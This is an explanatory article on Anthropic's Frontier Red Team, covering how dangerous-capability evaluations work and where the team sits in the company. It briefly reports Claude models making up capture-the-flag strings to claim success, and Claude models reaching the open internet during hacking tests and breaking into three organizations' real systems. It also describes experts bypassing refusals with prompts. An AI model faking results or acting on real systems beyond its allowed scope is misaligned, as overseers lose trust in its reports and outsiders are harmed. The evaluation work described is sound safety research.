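# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its place in the company's policy organization

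## What the Frontier Red Team does

The Frontier Red Team is a research group at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. It tests how much harm those models could help someone do, mainly in biology, hacking, and work that a model does largely on its own. Logan Graham, a machine-learning researcher and former adviser to the British prime minister, has led it since November 2022. For years it belonged to the company's policy organization, under the co-founder Jack Clark. In March 2026 it moved with Clark into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute.

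OpenAI and Google DeepMind run similar tests on their own models. According to Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, Anthropic's team was unusual because it reported to the head of policy, while rival companies keep such teams closer to security and research, and because it had explicit instructions to publicize its findings.

### Red teams, and whom this one protects

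In computer security, a red team is a group that a company pays to break into its own network, so that it can fix the weaknesses before a real intruder finds them. AI companies adopted the term for adversarial testing of a model. Anthropic's early red teaming used crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. By the time it published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company had turned to testing for abilities that bear on national security. This work needs specialists, because almost anyone can recognize an abusive answer but few people can judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

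Graham also told Goldman that a security red team protects an organization from outside attackers, while his team is meant to protect society from Anthropic's own models. Its members try to work out how a model could help someone cause harm, and what next year's models will be able to do that today's cannot. In sworn testimony at a U.S. House hearing in December 2025, Graham described the job as building "an early warning system for advanced risks from AI".

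The team's interest in next year's models explains some experiments that hardly look like tests for danger. On the team's blog, Anthropic reports letting Claude manage a small shop in its office for about a month, and measuring how much Claude helped staff do complex tasks with a robot dog. These experiments give an idea of how close models are to running a business unaided or acting on the physical world.

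The team studies beneficial uses of models as well as harmful ones. In a recruiting post, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, team member Heaton (2025) asks whether models can design bioweapons or speed up vaccine research, and whether they can run huge cyberattacks or defend critical infrastructure. Defence has since become part of the formal mission. In late 2026, the team's page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, listed its aims as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences against them. One recent project used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries. The team occasionally tests competitors' models too. In an experiment on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that Anthropic published in December 2025, two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 found exploitable flaws worth a combined $4.6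 million.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Most of this work relies on one kind of test, the dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, whether or not it would do so in normal use. Testing for ability matters because a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and someone who tricks or steals the model can bypass the refusals and use that ability.

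An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. Heaton says the team's researchers begin by asking what it would mean for a model to be dangerous in a given field, how it could cause a catastrophe, and what it would need to be able to do.

Suppose, for example, that the evaluators are worried about a petty criminal with no training who wants to steal a small firm's payroll file. The thief has to find an internet-facing machine, get into it, move from there to the server that holds the file, and copy the file out. The evaluators suspect that a model would help most with the move to the server, so they test that step.

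For the task, the evaluators build a copy of such a network, with ten machines sealed off from the internet, and hide a random string of characters on the last one. The model gets control of the first machine and four hours to find the string. Nobody can guess a random string, so the evaluators can check any report of success in a second. They need this check because a model may make up a string. Keane Lucas, a researcher on the team, told the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2025 that Claude sometimes made up flags, as such strings are called in hacking contests.

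The pass mark comes before the first run. The evaluators write down that three successes in ten attempts will count as a dangerous result, so that nobody can move the line after seeing the score. (In this kind of test, passing is the bad news.)

The evaluators then need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. They give the same network to ten professional security testers, nine of whom find the string, and to ten computer science students with no security training, one of whom does. They can then see that a model that succeeds three times in ten does better than the untrained thief they are worried about, but much worse than a professional.

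On the first run the model scores zero out of ten. It refuses four times, and in the other six attempts it loses track of what it has already tried. The evaluators then try to draw out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They switch to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, add scanning tools and a file for notes, and let it start again after a dead end. The score rises to four out of ten, which reverses the conclusion even though the model has learned nothing new. The higher score is the one to act on, since a determined criminal could make many of the same improvements.

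Even after all that effort, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model can score zero on a task it sometimes completes. If a model succeeds one time in ten on average, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A criminal who makes fifty attempts with the same model will get in at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^50, which is more than 99 percent.

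The evaluators could also give the model to ten new students and see how they do with its help. If six find the string where one did before, the model has made a large difference, even if it does poorly alone. Researchers call this uplift, which Graham defined for the U.S. House as an estimate of how much people gain from using a model, compared with attempting the same task without one.

The real tests follow this pattern on a larger scale. Heaton describes engineers who build the sealed environments, automate the analysis of results, and write software around a model to "squeeze the best possible performance" from it. Graham told the House that the cybersecurity tests amount to giving models the hacking tasks one might give a person. He said models failed most basic tasks in 2023, managed them reliably in 2024, and began to beat humans in some head-to-head contests in 2025. Anthropic's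 *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in parts of biology. Anthropic judged at the time that the models still fell short of its thresholds for substantially higher national security risk.

### The rules and safeguards behind the tests

The thresholds are part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) centers on a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish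 such a framework, and 11 others have followed.

The safeguards come in grades, called AI Safety Levels. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of stricter measures that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. They include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and blocks on answers that might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Goldman credits the Frontier Red Team's assessments with leading to that step, and reads the label as a finding that Opus 4 significantly helps people build such weapons. Anthropic itself described the step as "precautionary and provisional", which is a weaker claim, because a company can take a precaution before it is sure of the danger. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) the safety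 levels appear only in an appendix.

Many of the blocks depend on classifiers, which are programs that here sort conversations into harmless and concerning. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company runs them continuously on what users type and what the model answers, looking for uses that break its rules. If an evaluation shows that a model can provide dangerous information, the classifier has to stop people from getting it, preferably without blocking students' ordinary biology questions.

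### Who is on the team

Graham studied economics in Canada and earned a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. He worked at 10 Downing Street as a special adviser to the prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022. In the CV he gave Congress, he says he conceived and wrote the UK's national AI strategy and oversaw others, including its biosecurity strategy. He was at Anthropic four months after leaving Downing Street.

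The Frontier Red Team's work probably began in 2022, the usual founding date, as one person's project, and a proper team formed around it the following year. Graham's CV lists him as head of the team from November 2022, and he told Congress that its work on cybersecurity goes back to late 2022. But in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, which dates from after July 2023, Anthropic wrote that an unnamed former UK government official, almost certainly Graham, was leading the work and "is launching a new research team".

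The people Graham hired come from several fields. In September 2025, according to Goldman, they included three physicists and a bioengineering expert. Lucas, who gave the DEF CON talk, is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Graham said he wanted "craftiness" above any other quality or any particular background. He also said that people who choose to join are probably more convinced than most that AI models will keep improving. Such people may readily look for new dangers and be reluctant to rule them out.

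The team has stayed small. The Wall Street Journal's Sam Schechner counted 11 people in December 2024, and by September 2025 there were about 15, running thousands of tests. These figures exclude the "dozens of external contractors" mentioned in Graham's CV. The nearest later figure is for the whole Anthropic Institute, which had about 30 people from three research groups when it opened in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. If the red team still had 15 people, it made up about half of the new unit. Graham was still in charge that July, according to Revell's *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026).

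### The neighbouring teams

Three other groups at Anthropic do work that an outsider could easily confuse with the red team's.

- Safeguards deals with how people use and abuse Claude now, and it has red-teamers of its own, whose job in Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is to attack the company's products in search of openings for things like payment fraud and account manipulation.
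- Alignment studies how the models themselves behave and trains them to be helpful, honest and harmless, which by the description in Anthropic's *Alignment* includes shaping Claude's persona.
- Public Policy argues for the company's positions with governments, and when Anthropic put Sarah Heck in charge of it in March 2026, the subjects it listed ran from model transparency to export controls and household energy bills.

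The Frontier Red Team usually studies what a model can do, while the Alignment team studies what it is inclined to do and why. Their reports on a series of accidents in 2026 show this difference. In July the Frontier Red Team published Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which explained how Claude models had reached the open internet during hacking tests and broken into the real systems of three organizations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The post also set out what the company would change. In September the Alignment team published Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth case and examined how the models had behaved.

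In 2025, Safeguards and the other safety and security teams reported to Anthropic's technical leaders, while the Frontier Red Team reported to Clark, whose organization dealt with governments and public debate. An assessor's manager influences what the assessor studies, who hears the result and what happens next. In the example of the payroll file and the ten machines, somebody had to decide to test for this theft rather than for many other harms. The score of four out of ten could go only to the engineers preparing the release, or also to a government agency or onto a public blog. The release could then go ahead or wait for better safeguards. The question is how much it has mattered that the Frontier Red Team's manager came from policy.

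## Where the team has sat since 2022, and the reasons given

Jack Clark has been in charge of the Frontier Red Team at every stage for which good evidence exists, first in his policy organization and since March 2026 in the Anthropic Institute. But there is almost no evidence from the first year, and much of the record consists of job ads, which Anthropic wrote to attract engineers and may not have kept up to date.

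### A research team inside policy

The earliest clue is in a note on research priorities that Anthropic published some time after July 2023. It lists six teams (Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety) and places Graham, the former UK official who led the red-teaming work, outside all of them. Policy isn't on the list, so Graham may already have been working for Clark, but he could equally have reported to a research leader or directly to the chief executive.

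The first clear statement of where the team sat is in an undated job ad. In it, Anthropic said it was building a team to study and reduce extreme risks from future models, and called it "a technical research team within the Policy team" that collaborated closely with the company's researchers. The wording suggests that the team barely existed yet, which would probably date the ad to late 2023 or early 2024. If so, the team was in policy from the start. The ad is fairly good evidence, because a company has little reason to mislead applicants about which department they will join.

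The duties in the ad were an unusual mix for a policy department. A new hire might fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow task) to see whether it became superhuman on a test, work through a threat model with a national security expert, try out a new training procedure, or brief a government. Anthropic wanted people who had led technical research and knew how to train models, and it offered them $250,000 to $450,000 a year. By early 2026, the range for similar jobs was $320,000 to $850,000.

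In February 2025, Heaton described the team's position differently, as "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations". He worked there, so he knew whom he dealt with every day. But he was writing on his personal website to recruit AI researchers and engineers, some of whom might have been put off by a job in a policy department, and people can be embedded in a group without reporting to anyone in it. The simplest reading is that the team's boss was in policy and many of its daily colleagues were in research, though the team may have formally had two bosses during that period. The following month, Anthropic filed the team's progress report under "Policy" on its website, which is weak evidence of who managed the team.

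Goldman's article of September 2025 is the strongest evidence of where the team sat at any date before the move. Goldman spoke to both Graham and Clark, and placed the team in Clark's policy division. Clark defended the placement to her.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Research* page listed the Frontier Red Team among the company's research teams, along with Interpretability and Alignment. The page grouped teams by the kind of work they did, regardless of who managed them, so later pages that call it a research team are not evidence that the team has left Clark's part of the company.

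### The move to the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which it formed from three existing groups: the Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI in practice; and Economic Research, which tracks the effects on jobs and the wider economy. Clark kept the red team when he became Head of Public Benefit, a new role in which he leads the Institute. Sarah Heck, who had joined the company as Head of External Affairs, became Head of Public Policy and took over the work of arguing for the company's positions.

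The Institute exists to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds its most advanced models, and to work with outsiders on the problems that come up, from lost jobs to AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic promised candid reports, drawing on information that only a company building such models has. It also said the Institute would listen to workers, industries and communities, and that what they told it would influence both its research and the company's choices. The announcement includes no mechanism for influencing the company's choices, such as a right to be consulted before a release.

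The red team's new colleagues mostly study society and the economy. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, joined the Institute to lead its work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI, was to connect the economic research to the training of models. Anthropic also planned new teams on forecasting and the legal system, and a small analytical staff to combine the research and "broadcast" it. Of the three groups that formed the Institute, only the red team specializes in testing for catastrophic harm.

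The Institute and Public Policy are separate teams with different heads. According to the announcement, they also have different jobs. Public Policy covers subjects on which Anthropic already has "defined priorities and perspectives", while the Institute is supposed to find things out. Anthropic did not say whom Heck reports to, so it's less clear how far apart the teams are in the hierarchy. If she reports to Clark, they are branches of one organization, much as before. If she reports to the chief executive or someone else, the red team is no longer in the part of the company that lobbies.

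Job ads from the following weeks make this harder to settle. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, online on March 27, and *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, online on April 6, both still placed the team "within Anthropic's Policy organization." So did a third ad, for work on autonomous systems, which was on Anthropic's job board as late as May 27.

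Most likely, nobody updated the text. A job board's copy of the third ad, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* (2026), is dated March 7 and already includes the sentence about the Policy organization. The three ads also share much of their opening, which suggests someone copied it from one to the next. If the text is out of date, the ads are evidence only of where the team sat before the reorganization.

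It's also possible that people at Anthropic kept using "Policy organization" for everything under Clark, including the Institute. The Cyber ad gives this some support. It places the red team inside the Policy organization, but also lists "Policy" beside Security and Safeguards among the partner teams a senior hire would work with. Since a team is unlikely to be described as a partner of its own department, "Policy" probably meant both a large organization and a smaller group within it that dealt with governments. If so, the red team was already somewhat separate from the advocates when they shared a boss, and the March announcement changed less than the new titles suggest.

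### Signs of a later change

The evidence from the second half of 2026 is thinner. In July, Anthropic advertised for someone to lead the team's cyber work. The team description in that ad, *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026), opens with a group the company was "forming" as part of its work on cybersecurity, whereas the spring ads opened with the Policy organization. Someone had rewritten the standard text by then, which is consistent with the view that the old wording was out of date but doesn't prove that the team had a new manager.

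In the autumn, Anthropic invited experienced technical people from other fields to apply for a residency, a paid research placement of six weeks to six months. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a summary that software extracted from the British version of the ad, lists "AI security and frontier red-teaming" among the research teams involved. The list probably groups teams by type of work, as Anthropic's website did in 2025, when the red team certainly reported to Clark, so it is weak evidence that the team had moved to the research side. In November 2026 Anthropic described the team on its own page under the heading "Bridging research and policy" and named no parent unit, so that page doesn't show where the team reported either.

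The March announcement is therefore the latest clear statement of where the team sits in the company. Later evidence is consistent with it but too weak to confirm it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, is relevant to how much power the team's boss has. Under the plan in the filing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The share will not carry votes for the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and those directors will make up a majority of the board. As a co-founder, Clark should be one of the seven, which would give the red team's manager a share in the control of the company whatever his department was called. A hired head of policy might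 have had much more trouble getting a hearing for an unwelcome test result.

### What Clark and Graham have said

Clark told Goldman that putting the team in his policy organization was a "very intentional decision". He also said the team's work was to produce evidence that could guide both the company's decisions and public debate. The second statement seems to explain the first, although Goldman doesn't quote Clark connecting them. He was speaking almost three years after Graham began the work, so he may have been explaining why the team was still in policy more than how it got there.

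The early job ad makes it less likely that Clark came up with this explanation afterwards. When the team was just starting, Anthropic already argued that clear demonstrations of risk would help researchers develop fixes and help identify government policies that encourage safety. A few months earlier, in July 2023, Anthropic first described its work on national security risks and mentioned chief executive Dario Amodei's recent Senate testimony and the voluntary commitments on security testing that AI companies had made at the White House five days before.

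Graham put more weight on speed and publicity. He told Goldman that, as far as he knew, no other team had the explicit task of finding these risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". He said the team had worked out many of the difficulties in deciding which findings were too sensitive to share and who was responsible for dealing with them. Graham did not offer these remarks as reasons for the team's place in the company, but Goldman wrote that its duty to publicize reflected its unusual placement.

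Clark also hoped that publishing would lead others to study the same risks and that a community would form around the work. He said he expected this to eventually create a far larger market for AI than exists today, but insisted that safety was the main purpose.

### Whether a research team could do the same

These are all good reasons to have a Frontier Red Team, but they are reasons to put it in the policy organization only if a team under technical leaders would do the same work less well.

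Placing the team in policy has no obvious advantage for decisions inside the company. The people who train a model and prepare it for release need the test results, and a team that works for the same managers can easily get results to them. Such a team may also get earlier access to unfinished models. Heaton's description suggests that the red team solved this problem by working closely with research. In early 2025 he was recruiting engineers to design and run the evaluations that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires, which are closely tied to release decisions.

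A year later, the advertised work had changed somewhat. The three ads from early 2026 focus on defences and on self-improving autonomous systems, and they don't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy. In two of them, Anthropic still promises that the work will inform decisions "at the highest levels of the company", and in the third it expects the researcher to shape product, safeguards and training decisions. A team can evidently have this kind of influence from inside a policy organization, but nothing in the ads suggests that it has more influence there than it would have elsewhere.

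The case for keeping the team in policy is stronger on public debate, but publishing alone doesn't support it, because Anthropic's research-side teams also publish a great deal. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 39 posts by the Frontier Red Team, 50 by Alignment and 35 by Interpretability, and Alignment also has a separate blog. The research-side teams publish unflattering results too. Alignment, for example, issued the September 2026 assessment of how Claude models had behaved when they broke into real systems.

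Researchers mostly write for other researchers, who want to know whether a method is sound and whether they can build on it, while a senator or defence official wants to see what a model can do and how soon it will matter. The red team advertises for people who can turn technical findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public, and Heaton mentions safe demonstrations of dangerous capabilities for experts and other interested parties. Building a good demonstration can take weeks and may add nothing to a scientific paper, so a head of research might reasonably see it as a distraction, while a head of policy is likely to reward it. This seems to be the best argument for the original placement, although neither Clark nor Graham put it quite this way.

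One of Clark's examples shows how the arrangement helped him. Anthropic had told the White House that it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and Clark said this prediction came directly from the kind of tests the red team was running. The tests included complex hacking tasks with many steps, on which scores kept rising. He trusted the scores because Anthropic had never published the tests, which he thought made them impossible to game.

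Keeping a test secret prevents a model from having seen the answers in its training data, but the model can still exploit a mistake in how the test is built, so "impossible" is too strong. Secrecy is also a disadvantage in public debate, because outsiders can't check the tests that a prediction rests on. A head of policy who had to ask another department for these results could still have used them in Washington, but he would probably have known less about them and could not have decided which tests to run next.

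Graham stressed speed, but that is if anything an argument for putting the team in research. To find a risk quickly, a team needs early access to new models and enough computing power to test them thoroughly, and in most AI companies the technical leaders control both. Once the team has found something dangerous, policy staff can help it decide whom to tell before making the finding public, and they may already know the right official to call. But a team in research could still ask them for that help.

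The 2026 reorganization gives some indication of which reason mattered most. Anthropic placed the red team in the unit whose declared purpose is to tell the world what the company is learning, which fits what Clark and Graham had said the year before. It could have left the team with Heck when she took over Public Policy if it had mainly wanted the team close to its lobbying, or moved it to the technical side if it had mainly wanted quick decisions about releases. The choice would fit equally well if Clark just wanted to keep a team he had overseen for years.

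### Reasons one can only infer

One plausible reason for the placement that doesn't appear in Clark's or Graham's remarks to Goldman is access to national security specialists. The early ad and Heaton's post both mention working with them, and a policy organization regularly talks to governments. Anthropic needed the Department of Energy's help, for instance, to test whether its models could reveal sensitive nuclear information. Access may well have influenced the decision, but the team didn't have to be in the policy organization to get it, since Clark's staff could have made the same introductions for a team in another department. In July 2025 Anthropic also set up an advisory council of former senators, senior defence officials and nuclear experts, which gave it similar contacts regardless of where the red team sat.

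Another possible reason is distance from the people who train the models. Testers who report to the builders may find it awkward to tell them that a model is dangerous, especially just before a release. The red team reported to Clark, who was not responsible for finishing the model on time. But its work stayed close to training. The early ad listed trying out new training procedures as part of the job. In 2026, Anthropic wanted the Autonomy engineer to build environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train defensive agents, AI systems that detect and stop hostile ones. Any distance was therefore in the reporting line, and it would have mattered mainly when Clark and the technical leaders disagreed.

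The placement may also be partly accidental. Clark had led policy work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Graham had a background in both government and machine learning, so he could have fitted into either policy or research. If Graham began his project under Clark, the simplest choice as it grew would have been to build the team there. This would be consistent with Clark's statement that the placement was intentional, because a company can have good reasons to keep an arrangement it didn't plan. There is too little evidence about 2022 and 2023 to say whether this happened.

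### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Goldman noted in September 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their testers closer to security and research, though either company may have reorganized since. OpenAI's red-team results fed into its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

If she was right, a company can run dangerous-capability evaluations, connect the results to rules about safeguards, and involve outsiders without putting its testers in policy. Dan Lahav, who runs a startup that evaluates advanced models, told Goldman that Anthropic's team was among the most unusual in the industry because its members had to be serious AI scientists who could also explain their results clearly. His firm had tested both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

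The claim that no rival team has explicit instructions to publicize its findings comes partly from Graham. He has an interest in the claim, and he qualified it himself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish results of dangerous-capability tests, usually in documents released with a new model. A team that publishes only with new models has little to report between releases, but Anthropic's team has used that time for projects involving hacking contests, robot dogs and an office shop.

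## How the team chooses what to test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires some of the Frontier Red Team's tests, such as those that check whether a model can help with biological weapons, but no rule required the team's robot dog experiment. Each test needs someone to name a threat, experts to work out how the harm would happen, and the team or a partner to build tasks for a model. Someone may then compare the results with a threshold. Different people often do these jobs, so the team's boss is only one of several people who could influence the choice of tests.

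### The 2023 biology project

The best-documented early case is a six-month project on biological weapons that Anthropic described in July 2023. Anthropic treated it as a trial of a method it could repeat in other fields, and seems to have chosen the subject itself. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote in a statement for U.S. senators that Anthropic "originally approached us" to red-team its models, and that his firm had been working with AI developers since February. Anthropic didn't name the experts it worked with, but the dates match, so Gryphon was very probably one of its partners.

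The RSP is very unlikely to have prompted the project, because Anthropic first published it that September. The White House commitments, which singled out biosecurity and cybersecurity, came when the work was almost over. But many AI researchers were already worried about such risks, and some had called for companies to monitor them.

The experts and Anthropic's staff first defined the threat model: what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often. One alarming answer usually isn't enough to build a weapon, which requires many correct pieces of information.

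Suppose a plan needs ten pieces, the user can't recognize a wrong answer, and the model gets each piece right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If the model improves to 95 percent on each piece, that chance rises to about 60 percent. A modest gain on single questions can therefore make a model much more dangerous.

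The biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours with the model. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public version, and learned how to bypass the model's refusals with prompts. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions to test for critical knowledge. Anthropic also developed automated quantitative evaluations so that it could test later models without calling the experts back each time.

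The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. These were rare in most, but not all, of the areas Anthropic studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with using the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fast, and might become a real danger within two to three years.

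Outsiders couldn't check these findings, because Anthropic kept the details secret. The comparison with the internet also seems to have relied on expert judgement, since Anthropic still wanted to run an experiment measuring the speed-up against a search engine. Anthropic also hadn't published a threshold to compare the results with. The forecast, which was for mid-2025 to mid-2026, has held up fairly well, since Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But Anthropic made the forecast itself and introduced the safeguards as a precaution.

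The project also tested remedies. Changes in training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and classifiers made it harder to collect a chain of expert answers. A classifier can be useful even if it misses some of those answers, because a plan with two or three pieces missing may fail.

### Who supplies the question

Outside scientists helped define the danger in biology from the start. For nuclear weapons, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the U.S. agency responsible for them, probed the models and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs.

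Other questions come from company rules and plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organized by threat model, starting with sabotage by a model acting on its own. This list of threats is broader than the red team's work, because much of the evidence on sabotage concerns what models are inclined to do, which the Alignment team studies. The red team may have taken the subject of one of its latest posts from the company's safety roadmap. The post is about cryptographic proofs that could show that an answer came from a particular model. The roadmap describes a long-shot goal, which Anthropic first called "provable inference", of making sure that nobody has tampered with a model's output.

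The red team also bases tests on misuse that colleagues see as it happens. In September 2026, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team reported that people were using AI models for surveillance and for work on drones. Because of these findings, the red team chose drone warfare as a subject for the tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which accompanied the report.

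For one test, the red team had models link social media accounts that belonged to the same person, using invented posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical sample. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, Mythos Preview had to work out where people had taken their photographs. Its median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of the online game GeoGuessr, though they saw different pictures. The team also tested how well models could write software for drones, entirely in simulation. Drones running Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches, but no model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged,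 dodging or surrounded by decoys.

The team sometimes chooses what to test based on its own guess about what is coming. In an ad for a cybersecurity researcher, Anthropic said the team thought models would reach expert level in 2026. In an ad for work on hardware, Anthropic said the team studies such abilities because of its "belief" that they might arrive very quickly. Research and product teams also make requests. In its ad for the Emerging Risks job, Anthropic preferred candidates with experience prioritizing requests.

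Outsiders also build many of the tasks. For its March 2025 progress report, Anthropic used a virology troubleshooting test designed by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Pattern Labs, a security firm, worked with the team on the hacking tests for Claude 4. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no existing public test of the ability to build exploits (working attacks on software flaws) was hard enough for Mythos Preview. They used two new academic benchmarks instead.

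One of these, ExploitBench, came from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 abilities that a computer can check. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 fully enough to run arbitrary code. The other benchmark, ExploitGym, came mainly from university researchers, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview solved 157 of its 898 tasks in the intended way within two hours each, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. The academics therefore defined success, although Anthropic ran the trials of its own models. Anthropic also gave the ExploitBench researchers the transcripts so that they could verify the results.

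Anthropic keeps much more control over thresholds. Its ad for a biosecurity researcher listed setting "thresholds of concern for AI capabilities" among the duties. Outside the RSP, there is often no threshold. The tests on photographs and drones compared models with one another, and sometimes with people, but Anthropic didn't give a score at which it would have to act. Such results can still lead to new safeguards, and Anthropic cited these tests as evidence for its new classifiers against surveillance and weapons work.

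### From weapons tests to robots and defences

The team has broadened what it tests since 2023. It started with biology, and by early 2025 it was also testing hacking and autonomous work for the RSP. During 2025 it added the office shop and the robot dog. In January 2026 it published *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, which describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a U.S. government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They wanted to find weaknesses before an attacker did.

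In its job ads from early 2026, Anthropic mentioned self-improving, autonomous systems and singled out "cyber-physical" ones, which act on the physical world through machines. The ad for work on autonomy said the engineer would build deliberately dangerous examples of such systems, as well as defensive agents. A sample project involved Claude controlling several kinds of robot at once.

Anthropic went on to do much of this work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) revisited the robot dog experiment in June 2026. In the original experiment, staff with no robotics expertise got more done, and worked faster, with Claude's help than a rival group that had only the internet. Anthropic later worked with Andon Labs, its partner on earlier projects, to test whether models could fly a drone to find and follow a target. Anthropic said models were on course to use ordinary robots almost as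 easily as they use software tools.

The team also worked on cryptography in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July, reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The team had also moved further into defence, with a scanner that looks for flaws in open-source software when its maintainers ask for a scan.

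### The Institute's agenda

On May 7, 2026, the red team's new parent, the Anthropic Institute, published *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), a list of research questions in four areas: the economy, "threats and resilience", the effects of AI on people and institutions, and AI that does research, including research on AI. Anthropic said many of the questions under threats and resilience would drive the red team's work.

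Some of those questions could lead directly to tests of models. Anthropic asks whether AI favours attackers over defenders in hacking and biology, whether automatic repairs and threat detection can keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and whether AI makes surveillance cheaper or more effective. The September tests on linked accounts and photographs are relevant to the surveillance question, though the team connected them to Threat Intelligence's findings and didn't mention the agenda.

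Other questions are about policy and can't be settled by a model's test scores. Anthropic wants to know how markets might price AI risks, and what governments and companies would need in a crisis, by analogy with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also asks how regulation and insurance, which take years to respond, can keep up with AI, which can advance in months. Answering these questions would take economists, lawyers and diplomats as well as engineers.

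The agenda only partly matches the focus the team had advertised a few months earlier. Self-improving AI appears under AI-driven research, an area Anthropic didn't assign to the red team, and the questions on threats don't mention robots. Anthropic expects to revise the agenda, so the mismatch may not last.

Anthropic says it developed the agenda with staff across the company and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. It also expects the Institute's work to become an important input to the Trust. The trustees would then receive answers to questions they helped write, which could make them less dependent on management to choose the subjects. But Anthropic didn't say which questions came from the Trust or whether the trustees could insist on one, so their influence could have ranged from a few comments to a veto.

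### A count of the team's posts

The team's blog gives some idea of what it has chosen to publish. A September 2026 copy of the blog's index lists ten posts. At least five more are missing from it:

- the full account of the nuclear work, to which Anthropic directed readers
- technical details of flaws that Mythos Preview found, which Anthropic released with its Project Glasswing for defenders
- an interactive picture of attackers' techniques, which Anthropic published in June 2026
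- the post by Cheng and colleagues on exploits
- a February 2026 report on more than 500 previously unknown flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, which Fortune (2026) covered

The table counts each of the 15 posts once. A post's subject is the field in which a model might cause or prevent harm, so defending a water plant counts as cybersecurity. Its reader is the group best able to use its main finding. That group is specialists for a benchmark, technique or set of flaws, policy readers for an argument about safety practice or cooperation with government, and general readers for an experiment anyone could follow.

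| Subject | Specialists | Policy readers | General readers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Running a business | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
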